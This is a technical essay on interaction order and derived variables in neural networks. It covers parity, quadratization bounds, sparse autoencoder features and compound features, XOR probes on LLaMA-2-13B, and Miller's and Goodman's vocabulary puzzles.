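Suppose each derived variable must be a yes-or-no function of two variables already on the list. The parity of $n$ bits then takes $n-1$ steps, each an XOR of two bits. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026), a study of how language models learn to reason in steps, arranges these steps as a tree. With bits coded as $\pm1$, the first level multiplies them in pairs, and each later level multiplies the previous level's products in pairs. Each product joins the list as a new variable $x_t = x_ux_v$. Eight bits require four products at the first level, two at the second and one at the third. The parity of 1,000 bits takes 999 steps in ten levels.

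No step has order above 2, but the parity has order 1,000 in the original bits. In general, suppose every layer computes bits of order at most $k$ in the bits of the layer before. The first layer's bits then have order at most $k$ in the inputs. A product of $k$ such bits has order at most $k^2$, and after $L$ layers the bound is $k^L$. Parity reaches this bound. With layers of order 2, six layers can reach order 64 and twenty can exceed a million. A low order at every layer therefore doesn't imply a low order in the inputs.

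The bound depends on the intermediate variables being bits. If they can be real numbers, it fails even for $k = 1$. The parity of $n$ bits has order $n$, but it can be computed in two steps of order 1. The first step counts the bits that are on, and the second applies a zigzag function that turns the count into the parity.

Two-bit steps can build every yes-or-no function, so limiting the order of each step rules out no functions unless the number of steps is also limited. A two-bit step can follow any of 16 rules and take its inputs from at most $n+s$ places, so $s$ steps can produce at most $\left(16(n+s)^2\right)^s$ functions. For 20 bits and 30,000 steps this is about $2^{1{,}012{,}000}$, out of $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ functions in total, so fewer than one in $10^{10{,}000}$ can be built in 30,000 steps or fewer. The parity of 20 bits needs only 19 steps. The inner product also needs 19,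 ten ANDs and nine XORs, so it is as simple as parity when measured by number of steps, even though it has order 20 under every XOR change.

### How many variables make a function quadratic

Researchers in optimisation have studied the cost of lowering the order to 2 because they have better methods for minimising quadratic functions of bits than for functions of higher degree. Rosenberg proposed the standard trick in 1975. Write bits as 0 and 1, choose two that appear together in a term of degree 3 or more, and replace their product $b_ib_j$ by a new bit $y$ throughout. Then add the penalty

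$$M\,(b_ib_j - 2b_iy - 2b_jy + 3y),$$

where $M$ is a large number. The penalty is zero when $y = b_ib_j$ and at least $M$ otherwise, so minimising the whole expression forces $y$ to equal the product. The penalty is itself quadratic, so the method enforces the definition of the new variable without raising the order again. Repeating this eventually leaves a quadratic function of the longer list.

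In *Quadratic reformulations of nonlinear binary optimization problems*, Anthony, Boros and colleagues worked out how long the list must be. Their construction for arbitrary functions divides the bits into two halves, such as the odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, and lists the product of every non-empty subset of each half. Any product of bits is then either on the list or the product of two entries. For 20 bits, the list has $2 \times (2^{10} - 1) = 2{,}046$ entries, including the 20 original bits. Every function of 20 bits has order at most 2 in these variables, although its polynomial may have over a million terms.

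It's not possible to do much better, even with a different list for each function. A list of $N$ yes-or-no variables has $1 + N + \binom N2$ products of at most two entries, and a function of order 2 is a weighted sum of these. The real-valued functions of $n$ bits form a space of $2^n$ dimensions. If the number of products is smaller than $2^n$, each list reaches only a lower-dimensional slice of that space. There are finitely many lists of $N$ variables, so all their slices together still miss almost every function. Anthony and colleagues made this argument for order 2, and the same count works for other orders. For 20 bits it gives:

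| Order allowed | Least number of yes-or-no variables for almost every real-valued function |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 1,448 |
| 3 | 185 |
| 4 | 72 |

So a claim of low order is informative if the derived variables must be bits, the output is a real number, and the claim includes the length of the list. The bounds don't apply to yes-or-no functions, because the function itself can be added as a derived variable. They also don't apply to real-valued derived variables, and sparse autoencoder features are usually real-valued.

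Functions with structure need fewer added variables. Anthony and colleagues found that a function of $n$ bits with degree at most $d$ needs on the order of $n^{d/2}$ of them in the worst case. A typical function of degree 8 has on the order of $n^8$ terms but needs only about $n^4$ added variables, which are the products of two bits and of four bits. A companion paper, *Quadratization of Symmetric Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (2014), shows that functions that depend only on how many bits are on, such as parity and majority, need at most $n-2$ added variables. Each of these indicates whether at least a certain number of bits are on.

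### A hidden layer that builds the derived variable

Someone who knew the function chose the derived variables in these constructions, but a network has to find them during training. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* using sparse parity, where the label is the parity of $k$ of $n$ random bits and the learner isn't told which $k$.

The task is hard because the parities of different subsets of fair bits are uncorrelated, so a subset that is wrong by even one bit predicts no better than chance. If three of 50 bits are relevant, there are 19,600 candidate triples. In principle, about 15 examples are enough to identify the right one, since each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates. But methods that learn only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, need a number of steps that grows roughly as $n^k$ to find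 $k$ relevant bits among $n$.

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network, including ones with a single hidden layer and simplified transformers, on 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. For almost every configuration, at least 5 of 25 random starts reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. The smallest networks and the transformers did so only with enough examples per training step. Accuracy typically stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. In a million runs of one setup, none succeeded early, as some would have if the networks had been guessing subsets at random until they found the right one.

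The networks were making progress that the accuracy did not reflect. Take a single neuron with equal weights on five bits in $\pm1$ coding, which is active when their sum is positive, and let the label be $x_1x_2$. Early in training, the update to the weight of bit $i$ is proportional to the average of $x_1x_2x_i$, where inputs that leave the neuron inactive count as zero. For bit 1, the product is $x_1x_2x_1 = x_2$, which averages $3/16$. For bit 3, it is $x_1x_2x_3$, which averages $-1/16$. The relevant weights therefore move three times as fast as the irrelevant ones, and in the opposite direction. These averages are Fourier coefficients of the neuron's on/off pattern. For a parity of $k$ bits, a relevant bit corresponds to a subset of size $k-1$ and an irrelevant bit to one of size $k+1$. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the coefficients a Fourier gap and show that training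 gradually amplifies it.

Once the weights have settled on the relevant bits, a few neurons are enough. Let $t$ be the number of relevant bits that are on. For three relevant bits, the parity in 0/1 coding is

$$\max(0,t) - 2\max(0,t-1) + 2\max(0,t-2),$$

which is 0, 1, 0 and 1 for $t = 0, 1, 2$ and 3. Each $\max$ is one neuron of the usual kind. The function has order 3 in the input bits and order 1 in the neurons, so an analyst who measured the order at the hidden layer would get a different answer from one who measured it at the input, and both would be right.

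Later experiments also produced compact solutions. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) added training rules that regulate how often neurons are active and reshape their connections. On sparse parity, the best networks ended with about seven active hidden neurons. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), networks with 1,000 hidden neurons learned the parity of three variables that were not inputs. The networks had to infer these variables from up to several hundred inputs as well as combine them.

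These tasks have at most four relevant bits, and the difficulty rises steeply with that number. Supplying the intermediate results makes learning much easier. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that the parity of a subset of the bits is hard to learn by gradient descent from the final answer alone, but that a transformer can learn it efficiently if it writes out the intermediate parities. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a favourable learning bound for the parity of all the bits when the model writes out intermediate steps, and a much weaker bound when it doesn't. Writing out the steps helps because each one is a derived variable of low order in what is already on the page, and is therefore easy to learn.

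### Counting combinations after adding features

Adding features can also increase the number of combinations to check. Suppose an analyst suspects that one of the 166,167,000 triples of 1,000 features triggers some behaviour. The analyst could add every pair as a new feature, so that a triple such as $abc$ becomes the pair of $ab$ and $c$. This lowers the order from 3 to 2, but the list now has 500,500 features, which form 125,249,874,750 pairs, about 750 times the number of original triples.

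Almost all of these pairs join two pair-features, so they involve four of the original features. There are about 41 billion sets of four, and each appears three times, as $ab$ with $cd$, $ac$ with $bd$, and $ad$ with $bc$. Each original triple appears six times, for example as $a$ with $bc$ and as $ab$ with $bc$. The analyst could check only the pairs that amount to triples and skip the duplicates, but that is the same as the original search over triples.

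A shorter list of added features helps only a little. Splitting the 1,000 features into two groups of 500 and adding only the pairs within each group takes 249,500 new features instead of 499,500. Any triple still becomes a pair, because at least two of its members are in the same group. But the enlarged list still has about 31 billion pairs.

Adding only the right pair would make the search much smaller. If the behaviour depends on $abc$, adding the single feature $ab$ gives a list of 1,001 features and 500,500 pairs, about 330 times fewer than the triples. But trying each possible pair with each remaining feature means checking every triple three times. The search is smaller only if we already know which derived variable to add, and the order does not reflect the work of finding it. Trained sparse autoencoders contain features that stand for combinations, so training may already have done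 some of this work.

### Redundant lists and impossible states

Derived variables make expansions ambiguous in the same way as directions that outnumber the dimensions. Let $z_1 = x_1$, $z_2 = x_2$ and $z_3 = x_1x_2$. The XOR of the two bits is then

$$z_3 = z_1z_2 = \tfrac12 z_3 + \tfrac12 z_1z_2 ,$$

which has order 1 in the first form and order 2 in the others. Since $z_1z_2z_3$ always equals 1, one can also add any multiple of $1 - z_1z_2z_3$, which raises the order to 3 without changing the function. We could define the order as the lowest that any expansion achieves. This gives a definite number for each list, but the order-$k$ shares have no such natural definition.

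The ambiguity arises because the inputs cannot produce every setting of the enlarged list. They produce only four of the eight settings of $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, the ones whose product is 1. For ten bits and all 45 of their pairwise products, only $2^{10}$ of the $2^{55}$ settings occur, or about one in 35 trillion. A function of the inputs has no defined value on the other settings, so different expansions of it can disagree there.

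A network does have an output in such states if an experimenter creates them. For example, Ma, Mei and Sala (*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, 2026) keep or remove subsets of a sparse autoencoder's features and record how the language model responds. Their theory assumes that the experimenter keeps or removes each feature independently of the others. If one feature is determined by two others, independent removal can leave it on when one of those two is off.

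To see the effect on a measurement, let features $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 1, let $c = ab$ also be on the list, and compare three networks whose outputs are $c$, $ab$ and $abc$. On every real input the three outputs are equal. Now take an input on which all three features are on, and keep or remove each with probability one half. The first-order residual, the fraction of the output's variance that no sum of individual effects explains, is different for each network:

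| Output computed from the features | On real inputs | After removing only $a$ | First-order residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | $ab$ | 1 | 0 |
| $ab$ | $ab$ | 0 | 1/3 |
| $abc$ | $ab$ | 0 | 4/7 |

The last two residuals follow from the order-1 shares of AND, which are 2/3 for two fair bits and 3/7 for three. The experiment found a real difference in how the networks use their features, but the difference concerns states that no input produces, so it is not evidence about the order of the function the networks compute on actual text.

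An experimenter could avoid impossible states by recomputing $c$ whenever $a$ or $b$ changes. Removing $a$ would then also remove $c$, and all three networks would behave identically, each with a residual of 1/3. This procedure measures the function in terms of $a$ and $b$, so the derived variable no longer affects the result. It also requires knowing that $c$ is derived from $a$ and $b$, which a trained dictionary does not show. Sampling only the states that real inputs produce would not require this knowledge, but the features would then be dependent and the ANOVA decomposition would no longer apply.

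## Combinations that language models store as single directions

Dictionaries learned from language models often contain features for combinations, so an interaction between two features in one dictionary can be a single feature in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with colours and shapes. Suppose every input is red, green or blue, and is a circle, a square or a triangle. A small dictionary can represent each input with two of six features, such as "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the same input with the single feature "blue square".

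With three colours and three shapes, functions of colour and shape form a nine-dimensional space, with one dimension for each combination. Sums of a colour effect and a shape effect form only a five-dimensional subspace (one dimension for the constant, two for colour and two for shape), so almost every function has order 2 in the six features for individual colours and shapes. Every function has order 1 in the nine features for combinations, because exactly one of these features is active at a time and its weight can equal the function's value for that combination.

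### Sparse autoencoders that learn pairs

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) presents the smallest case in which this can happen. Each data vector contained one feature from the pair $x_1$, $x_2$ and one from the pair $y_1$, $y_2$, at varying strengths. A small network learned to compress each vector from four numbers to two and then recover it. It placed $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions along one line, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ in opposite directions along a perpendicular line.

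Sparse autoencoders trained on these two-dimensional activations mostly found the diagonals, which stand for "$x_1$ and $y_1$", "$x_1$ and $y_2$" and so on. When the two strengths in each vector were equal, only one of five training runs found any original feature. Changing the learning rate or the weight on sparsity did not fix this. When the strengths were independent, nearly all runs found the four pairs cleanly. Training penalizes the sum of the coefficients, which helps explain the result. For a vector with both strengths at 1, that sum is $\sqrt2$ with one diagonal feature and 2 with two separate ones.

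The diagonals are the original directions rotated by 45 degrees, the same rotation that turned the product $z_1z_2$ into a difference of squares. Anders and colleagues tried to prevent the rotation by penalising features that point in similar directions, but this could not work here because the four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four original directions.

The pairs are arguably the features of this dataset. When the strengths are equal, every vector lies on a diagonal, and nothing in the data distinguishes the original directions. One commenter called the result a success for the autoencoder. Anders replied that it was a failure if the goal was to recover the known features, but conceded that the autoencoder might be unable to learn which basis the data came from.

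A further experiment partly addresses the objection. Three quarters of the vectors now contained only one feature, so $x_1$ often appeared alone in the autoencoder's training data. The penalty on such a vector is lower with the original directions, at 1 instead of $\sqrt2$. More runs learned these directions, but many still learned pairs. Anders and colleagues expected the problem to shrink with larger sets of features, because two sets of $n$ features form $n^2$ pairs and each pair becomes rare.

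### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries also divide general features into specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mathematics feature that splits into features for algebra, geometry and other branches. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded ordinary text.

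Splitting a feature in this way does not raise the order of functions that use it. If the general feature is on exactly when one of its specific features is on, it equals their sum. A weighted sum can therefore use the specific features in place of the general one, and a product of "mathematics" and another feature becomes a sum of products of two features each.

In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature represents the general concept there instead. Suppose a dictionary has a feature $D$ for dogs and a feature $C$ for corgis. Every corgi is a dog, so after absorption the dog feature becomes $D - C$, which is off for corgis. The interaction order again stays the same, but the label "dog" is now misleading. If an analyst removes that feature to see what the model does without the concept of a dog, the removal will have no effect on corgi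 inputs.

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the general feature intact by building the hierarchy into the autoencoder. They represented "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a correction that applies only to dogs. Each general feature has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when that feature is active and selects one of 16 or 64 specific features. They trained the full autoencoder on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, recorded while it was processing Wikipedia text. The hierarchical autoencoder reconstructed the activations better than an ordinary one and learned groups such as "marriage" with "engagement" and "divorce" beneath it.

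### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger autoencoder only divides up the features of a smaller one. They used eight autoencoders trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. In a method they call stitching, they moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error.

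The result depended on how closely the new feature's direction matched an existing one. In GPT-2, features whose best match had a cosine similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the error, so they added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Features with a closer match usually increased the error, because two features were now reconstructing the same part of the activation, so these features had to replace their counterparts. By adding the new features and then swapping the matching ones, Leask and colleagues moved from 768 features to 12,288 in four steps, and both operations reduced the error on average. They chose the threshold after looking at the data, and used 0.4 for Gemma, so the distinction between new and familiar features is partly a matter of convention.

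Some features in the larger dictionaries closely matched several features in the smaller ones, as "blue square" would match both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues broke down such features by training a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's features instead of on activations. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction as a sum of a few others. The parts of a feature for Einstein, for example, included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled features of smaller dictionaries.

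Leask and colleagues concluded that training ever larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce one complete list of indivisible features, and they were unsure whether such a list exists. They recommended trying several sizes for each task. Their decomposition of "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" does not show that smaller dictionaries provide such a list either. Those three features also describe Max Planck, so something else must distinguish Einstein.

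### Whether the network has combined the features

A compound feature in a dictionary does not show that the network has combined its parts. Let the bits $a$ and $b$ record whether an input has each of two properties, and average the activation vector over all inputs with the same values of $a$ and $b$. The four averages always have the form

$$h(a,b) = h_0 + a\,p + b\,q + ab\,r ,$$

where $p$, $q$ and $r$ are vectors. If $r = 0$, the average activation is a sum of separate effects. This was the case in the toy model, where the network simply added the directions of an $x$ feature and a $y$ feature, and yet the autoencoders learned features for pairs. If $r$ is not zero, the activation itself contains an interaction between the two properties. An ordinary autoencoder can reproduce that interaction only indirectly, for example with a feature that is active when both properties are present.

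*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) instead adds interactions to the autoencoder explicitly. The encoder is ordinary and gives each feature a coefficient $z_i$. The decoder adds up the features' directions as usual, then adds a vector for each pair of active features, multiplied by $z_iz_j$, and one for each triple, multiplied by $z_iz_jz_k$. The paper's main example is "Starbucks". An ordinary dictionary can have a separate feature for the company, or it can activate "star" and "coffee" together, which doesn't distinguish the company from a text that mentions both. PolySAE can represent the company by the product of the two features.

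A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, and storing a vector of 768 numbers for each would take about a hundred billion numbers. PolySAE avoids this by computing 64 weighted sums $t_k$ of the coefficients and using

$$\sum_{k=1}^{64}\left(\lambda_2\,t_k^2\,c_k + \lambda_3\,t_k^3\,d_k\right)$$

for the extra terms, where the vectors $c_k$ and $d_k$ and the numbers $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are learned. Multiplying out the squares and cubes gives all the pairs and triples. In GPT-2 Small this adds about 3 per cent to the number of parameters. The extra terms have order 3 in the features but order 1 in the 64 sums, for the same reason that eigenvectors removed the cross terms from a quadratic form.

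### Testing PolySAE against mere co-occurrence

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE and ordinary autoencoders, each with 64 features active at a time, on four language models ranging in size from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B. They tested how well the single most informative feature could classify texts, for example by language or by the writer's profession. On a 0-to-100 scale that combines precision and recall, PolySAE scored about 8 points higher on average. The gain was 11 to 12 points on GPT-2 Small but only 1 to 5 on Gemma 2 2B.

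PolySAE's reconstruction error was about the same as an ordinary autoencoder's, and often slightly higher, even though an ordinary autoencoder is a special case of PolySAE. When researchers replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions were also about equally good with either method. A dictionary without explicit interactions therefore described the activations about as accurately as one with second- and third-order terms, so accuracy alone gives no reason to say whether these models' features interact.

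To check whether the pair terms only recorded which features appear together, Koromilas and colleagues counted how often each pair was active at the same position in a million web texts. The strength of a pair's interaction had a correlation of 0.06 with this count. In an ordinary autoencoder, the covariance of two features' coefficients had a correlation of 0.82 with it, as expected, since covariance largely measures how often features appear together. The low correlation for PolySAE rules out the simplest explanation, that it gives strong interactions to frequent pairs, but does not establish that the strong interactions are meaningful.

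For that, Koromilas and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate how well interactions matched the concepts that their two features would suggest in combination. Of about 50 million pairs of the most active features, 292,361 had a non-negligible interaction. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of these and gave 8,550, or 12 per cent, a score above 0.9 out of 1, which makes them plausible compounds. Examples include the pair "genetic" and "mod", for "genetically-modified", and the triple "nuclear", "test" and "radiation", in a report about a missile test.

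Koromilas and colleagues tested whether steering with the learned directions affects what GPT-2 writes. For each of 27 compound concepts, they added the directions for its two parts to GPT-2's activations on 12 prompts and recorded how highly the model then ranked the word for the compound. With PolySAE's directions, the rank improved in 230 of 324 cases and worsened in three. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil", for example, led GPT-2 to the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE did better than an ordinary autoencoder on 21 of the 27 concepts. These results show that PolySAE's separate features are useful for steering and that GPT-2's later layers can combine them. They do not test the interaction terms, because the experiment added only the sum $d_i + d_j$ of the single-feature directions and left out the learned pair term.

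Combinations can also depend on how strongly features are active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) examines a small transformer that copies two inputs in order. The transformer represents the order by the relative strengths of the two inputs' features, without a separate feature for order. Autoencoders trained on its activations learned features whose values corresponded to different orderings. An analysis that recorded only whether each feature was active would lose the information in those values.

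### Reading XORs off LLaMA-2-13B

XOR is a sharper test than AND of whether an activation contains an interaction. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. If one probe can read $a$, another can read $b$, and the activations form four tight clusters, a third probe can usually read their AND by checking whether the sum of the first two readings is high. This works even if $r = 0$. But when $r = 0$, the four cluster averages are the corners of a parallelogram, and no linear probe can read the XOR because no threshold separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. If $r$ is not a linear combination of $p$ and $q$, there is a direction $w$ with $w\cdot p = w\cdot q = 1$ and $w\cdot r = -2$. The dot product of $w$ with each cluster average is then the XOR, $a + b - 2ab$, plus a constant.

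In January 2024 Marks reported that such XORs are readable in a language model. Newgas (2025) later tried to explain this with a toy model in *Compressed Computation*. Marks used 1,500 statements about where cities are and 1,500 negated ones. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", as in "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy." Each statement therefore had three bits: `has_alice`, `has_not`, and whether it was true. Marks recorded the 5,120 activations at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop of each statement. He then trained probes on 80 per cent of the statements and tested them on the rest.

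The XOR of `has_alice` and `has_not` has no obvious use in predicting text. Marks expected that probes could not read it, but they read it with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The baseline was 75 per cent, because a probe that computes the OR of the two bits would be right for three of the four combinations. The result also held when the names came at the end of the statement, and for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In another variation, Marks subtracted the average activation separately for negated and non-negated statements. Probes could then no longer read `has_not` itself, but they could still read its XOR with either of the other two bits.

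As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each part of the network, which keeps their sizes but destroys what the network learned. Probes could still detect `has_alice` and `has_not`, since the same word always produces the same starting activations. But the probe for their XOR no longer beat the 75 per cent accuracy that OR achieves. So passing two bits through many layers of this size does not automatically make their XOR readable.

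One reader questioned the data because some probes in the control scored well below 50 per cent. These scores may have arisen because the training and test statements were not independent. If exactly half of the statements about India are true, for example, a training portion with too many true ones leaves a test portion with too few. Marks reran the experiment with 10,000 generated texts to check that such scores did not occur with more data. Another researcher ran a similar test on an unnamed internal model with 100,000 Amazon reviews. Probes identified the name and the reviewer's sentiment with over 90 per cent accuracy but reached at most 75 per cent on their XOR, which a probe could achieve by computing OR instead. This result was preliminary and came from different conditions, but it suggests that not all pairs of readable features have a readable XOR.

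The XOR also accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than the bits themselves. Marks ranked perpendicular directions by how much the activations varied along them. `has_not` appeared along the first direction and `has_alice` along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. A readable XOR shows that the activation's highest order in the two bits is 2, but the order-2 share can still be small. In $\pm1$ coding, the coefficient of the XOR is $r/4$, and a short $r$ is enough to make the XOR readable as long as there is little noise.

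### Too many parities

If the XOR of any two readable features were also readable, the XOR of $a$ and $b$ could be XORed with $c$ to give another readable feature. Repeating this with $N$ features would make all $2^N - 1$ non-constant parities readable, which is over a million for 20 features. An analyst searching the activations for a feature with some property would then have to sort through many logical combinations that share that property on the available data.

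A language model can't make every parity of a large number of features exactly readable from its activations. Weighted sums of $d$ activations, plus a constant, form a space of at most $d+1$ dimensions. The $2^N$ parities of $N$ features are linearly independent, so they all fit in that space only if $2^N \le d+1$. For the 5,120 activations of LLaMA-2-13B, this allows at most 12 features. The limit is looser for probes, whose outputs need only fall on the right side of a threshold and may sometimes be wrong.

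Marks also pointed out a conflict with how often probes work on new kinds of data. Suppose we train a probe to read $a$ on data where $b$ is always off. In these data, $a$ is identical to $a\oplus b$, the XOR of $a$ and $b$, so the probe will use the directions for both. When $b$ is on, $a\oplus b$ is the opposite of $a$. If the two directions are perpendicular and the activations vary equally along them, their contributions cancel and the probe is no better than chance.

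Most of this conflict disappears if the activation varies less along the direction for $a\oplus b$ than along the direction for $a$. Let the activation be $\pm1$ along the direction for $a$ and $\pm s$ along the direction for $a\oplus b$. A probe that separates the two groups of training data as widely as possible weights the directions in proportion to 1 and $s$, so its readings are $\pm(1+s^2)$. When $b$ is on, they become $\pm(1-s^2)$, which still have the right sign if $s < 1$. At $s = 1/2$, the margin falls to 60 per cent of its former size, but without noise every answer is still correct.

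### Basic and derived features

One reply to Marks therefore distinguished basic features, along which activations vary strongly, from derived features such as XORs, along which they vary less. The variation should shrink with each further XOR, so XORs of two features might be readable while parities of many features are not. This would prevent the exponential growth, but it doesn't explain why training should produce readable XORs at all.

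Models may represent some XORs because they are useful. For example, a model that reads a negated statement has to reverse its truth value, which is an XOR with `has_not`. This explanation is less convincing for the XOR of "true" and "banana". A model could also compute many combinations in its early layers because any of them might be useful in later layers.

Other combinations may be side effects. Combining the first name Michael with the surname Jordan is useful to a model, because together they identify a person. Once the model has a feature for the AND, a probe can read the XOR as $a + b - 2ab$. Marks thought it most likely that many useful features are each slightly correlated with the AND of an arbitrary pair, and that a probe adds up these weak signals. Another suggestion was that the network computes $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present, because both use some of the same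 components. Any consistent difference makes $r$ nonzero. In a commenter's experiment with small random networks, probes could read XORs when the input contained many copies of each feature but not when it contained one, which supported a role for redundancy.

A feature can seem basic to a researcher without being basic to the network. In the Othello network that Lee and colleagues describe, a stone's colour seems more basic than whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, but probes read colour much less accurately. This result is also evidence against the claim that the XOR of two readable features is always readable. If the network represents whose turn it is in a linearly readable way, then colour is the XOR of two readable features, turn and ownership, but probes can't read it reliably.

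### The universal-AND problem

Newgas studied these side effects in networks small enough to understand completely. The universal-AND problem is to find a single hidden layer whose neurons can be combined in a weighted sum to give the AND of any pair of inputs. Newgas trained networks with 100 input bits, of which three were on at a time. These inputs form 4,950 pairs, but the networks in the main setting had only 1,000 neurons, too few for each pair to have its own.

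Every neuron contributed to every output. Its weight on each input took one of two values, typically about 0.1 or $-0.25$, with no visible pattern, and about three quarters of the weights were positive. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to the signs of their weights. If we ignore the other inputs and set the bias to 0.05, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

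| Inputs that are on | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so weighted sums of them can produce any function of the two bits:

| To read | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
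|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 4 | 8/3 | −4 | −8/3 |
| AND | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| XOR | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 |

The XOR requires larger weights than the first input, especially on the neurons with two negative weights, which make up only about a sixteenth of the total. If each group shares its weight equally among its neurons, the squared weights for the XOR sum to about 12 times those for the first input. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so when $a$ and $a\oplus b$ fit the training data equally well, the probe will tend to learn $a$. Newgas proposed this as a reason probes can transfer to new data even though XORs are readable, but notes that penalising absolute instead of squared weights can reverse the tendency in some cases.

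The other inputs add noise to these readings, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error grows with the square of the number of inputs that are on and is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. With ten or more inputs on, some networks failed to compute the interaction and instead output about 0.4 times the sum of the two bits. In principle, eight groups of neurons also allow combinations of three inputs to be read, but the errors grow quickly.

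Newgas found a similar pattern of readings after fixing the first layer's weights at random values and training only the final weighted sum. So a combination can be readable from a layer that never learned to compute it. In Marks's shuffled network, however, probes could not read the XOR. Random weights may be enough in the toy network but not in the language model, because the toy network had thousands of neurons for 100 clean inputs, while the language model's activations contain a lot of other information.

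### Which variables a probe can identify

A successful XOR probe shows that the activations contain an interaction between two bits, but not which bits are the network's variables. If $a$, $b$ and $a\oplus b$ are all readable, any two could be the basic variables, because each of the three is the XOR of the other two. The same is true of the three ways to divide the four suits of playing cards into pairs. The amount of variation along each direction can suggest which two are basic, but later layers can amplify a small signal or leave a large one unused.

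Finding out what later layers use requires an intervention. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that more complex probes may detect features the network does not use, and recommends changing the representation and observing how the model's performance changes. For an XOR, one would change the activation along the direction $w$ that reads it, without changing the readings of $a$ and $b$. If the output does not change, later layers probably do not use that reading on those inputs.

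If the output does change, the result is harder to interpret, because changing one of the three readings alone creates a state that no text produces. The derived variable $c = ab$ in the previous section had the same problem.

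## What could single out one set of variables

The symmetry between two bits and their XOR extends to larger changes of variables. In the three-bit example, someone who started with the new bits would regard $x_1$ as artificial, because it is the product of all three new bits. A reason to prefer one set of variables has to come from elsewhere, such as the data, the network's construction or its training.

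### Miller's weather and Goodman's grue

Philosophers met this symmetry when they tried to define what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. A natural answer is to count errors, but David Miller objected in 1974 that the count depends on the vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains his example, which describes the weather as hot or not, rainy or not, and windy or not. Now call the weather Minnesotan if it is hot exactly when it is rainy, and Arizonan if it is hot exactly when it is windy. "Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan" carries the same information as "hot, rainy, windy". Suppose the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy, which makes it Minnesotan and Arizonan too:

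| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Errors in hot, rainy, windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan | Errors in hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | 0 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Theory A | no | yes | yes | 1 | no | no | 3 |
| Theory B | no | no | yes | 2 | yes | no | 2 |
| Theory C | no | no | no | 3 | yes | yes | 1 |

Theory A is the most accurate of the three in the first vocabulary and the least accurate in the second. Apart from bit flips, Miller's change of vocabulary replaces each of the other two bits with its XOR with "hot". The error count from the first vocabulary has order 1 in the original variables because it is a sum of three separate errors, one for each variable. It has order 2 in the new variables because a theory is wrong about rain exactly when it is wrong about only one of "hot" and "Minnesotan".

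We cannot dismiss the new words just because their definitions contain "exactly when". If we start from the new vocabulary, the definition of rainy weather also contains it, because rainy weather is weather that is hot exactly when it is Minnesotan.

Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Among things that are either green or blue, "grue" is true when "green" and "examined before the date" are both true or both false, so it is again an XOR, but negated. The probe that Marks considered, trained only on data where $b$ is off, could likewise learn either $a$ or $a\oplus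 b$, because the two are equal on that data. Goodman proposed trusting words with a longer history of successful use in predictions.

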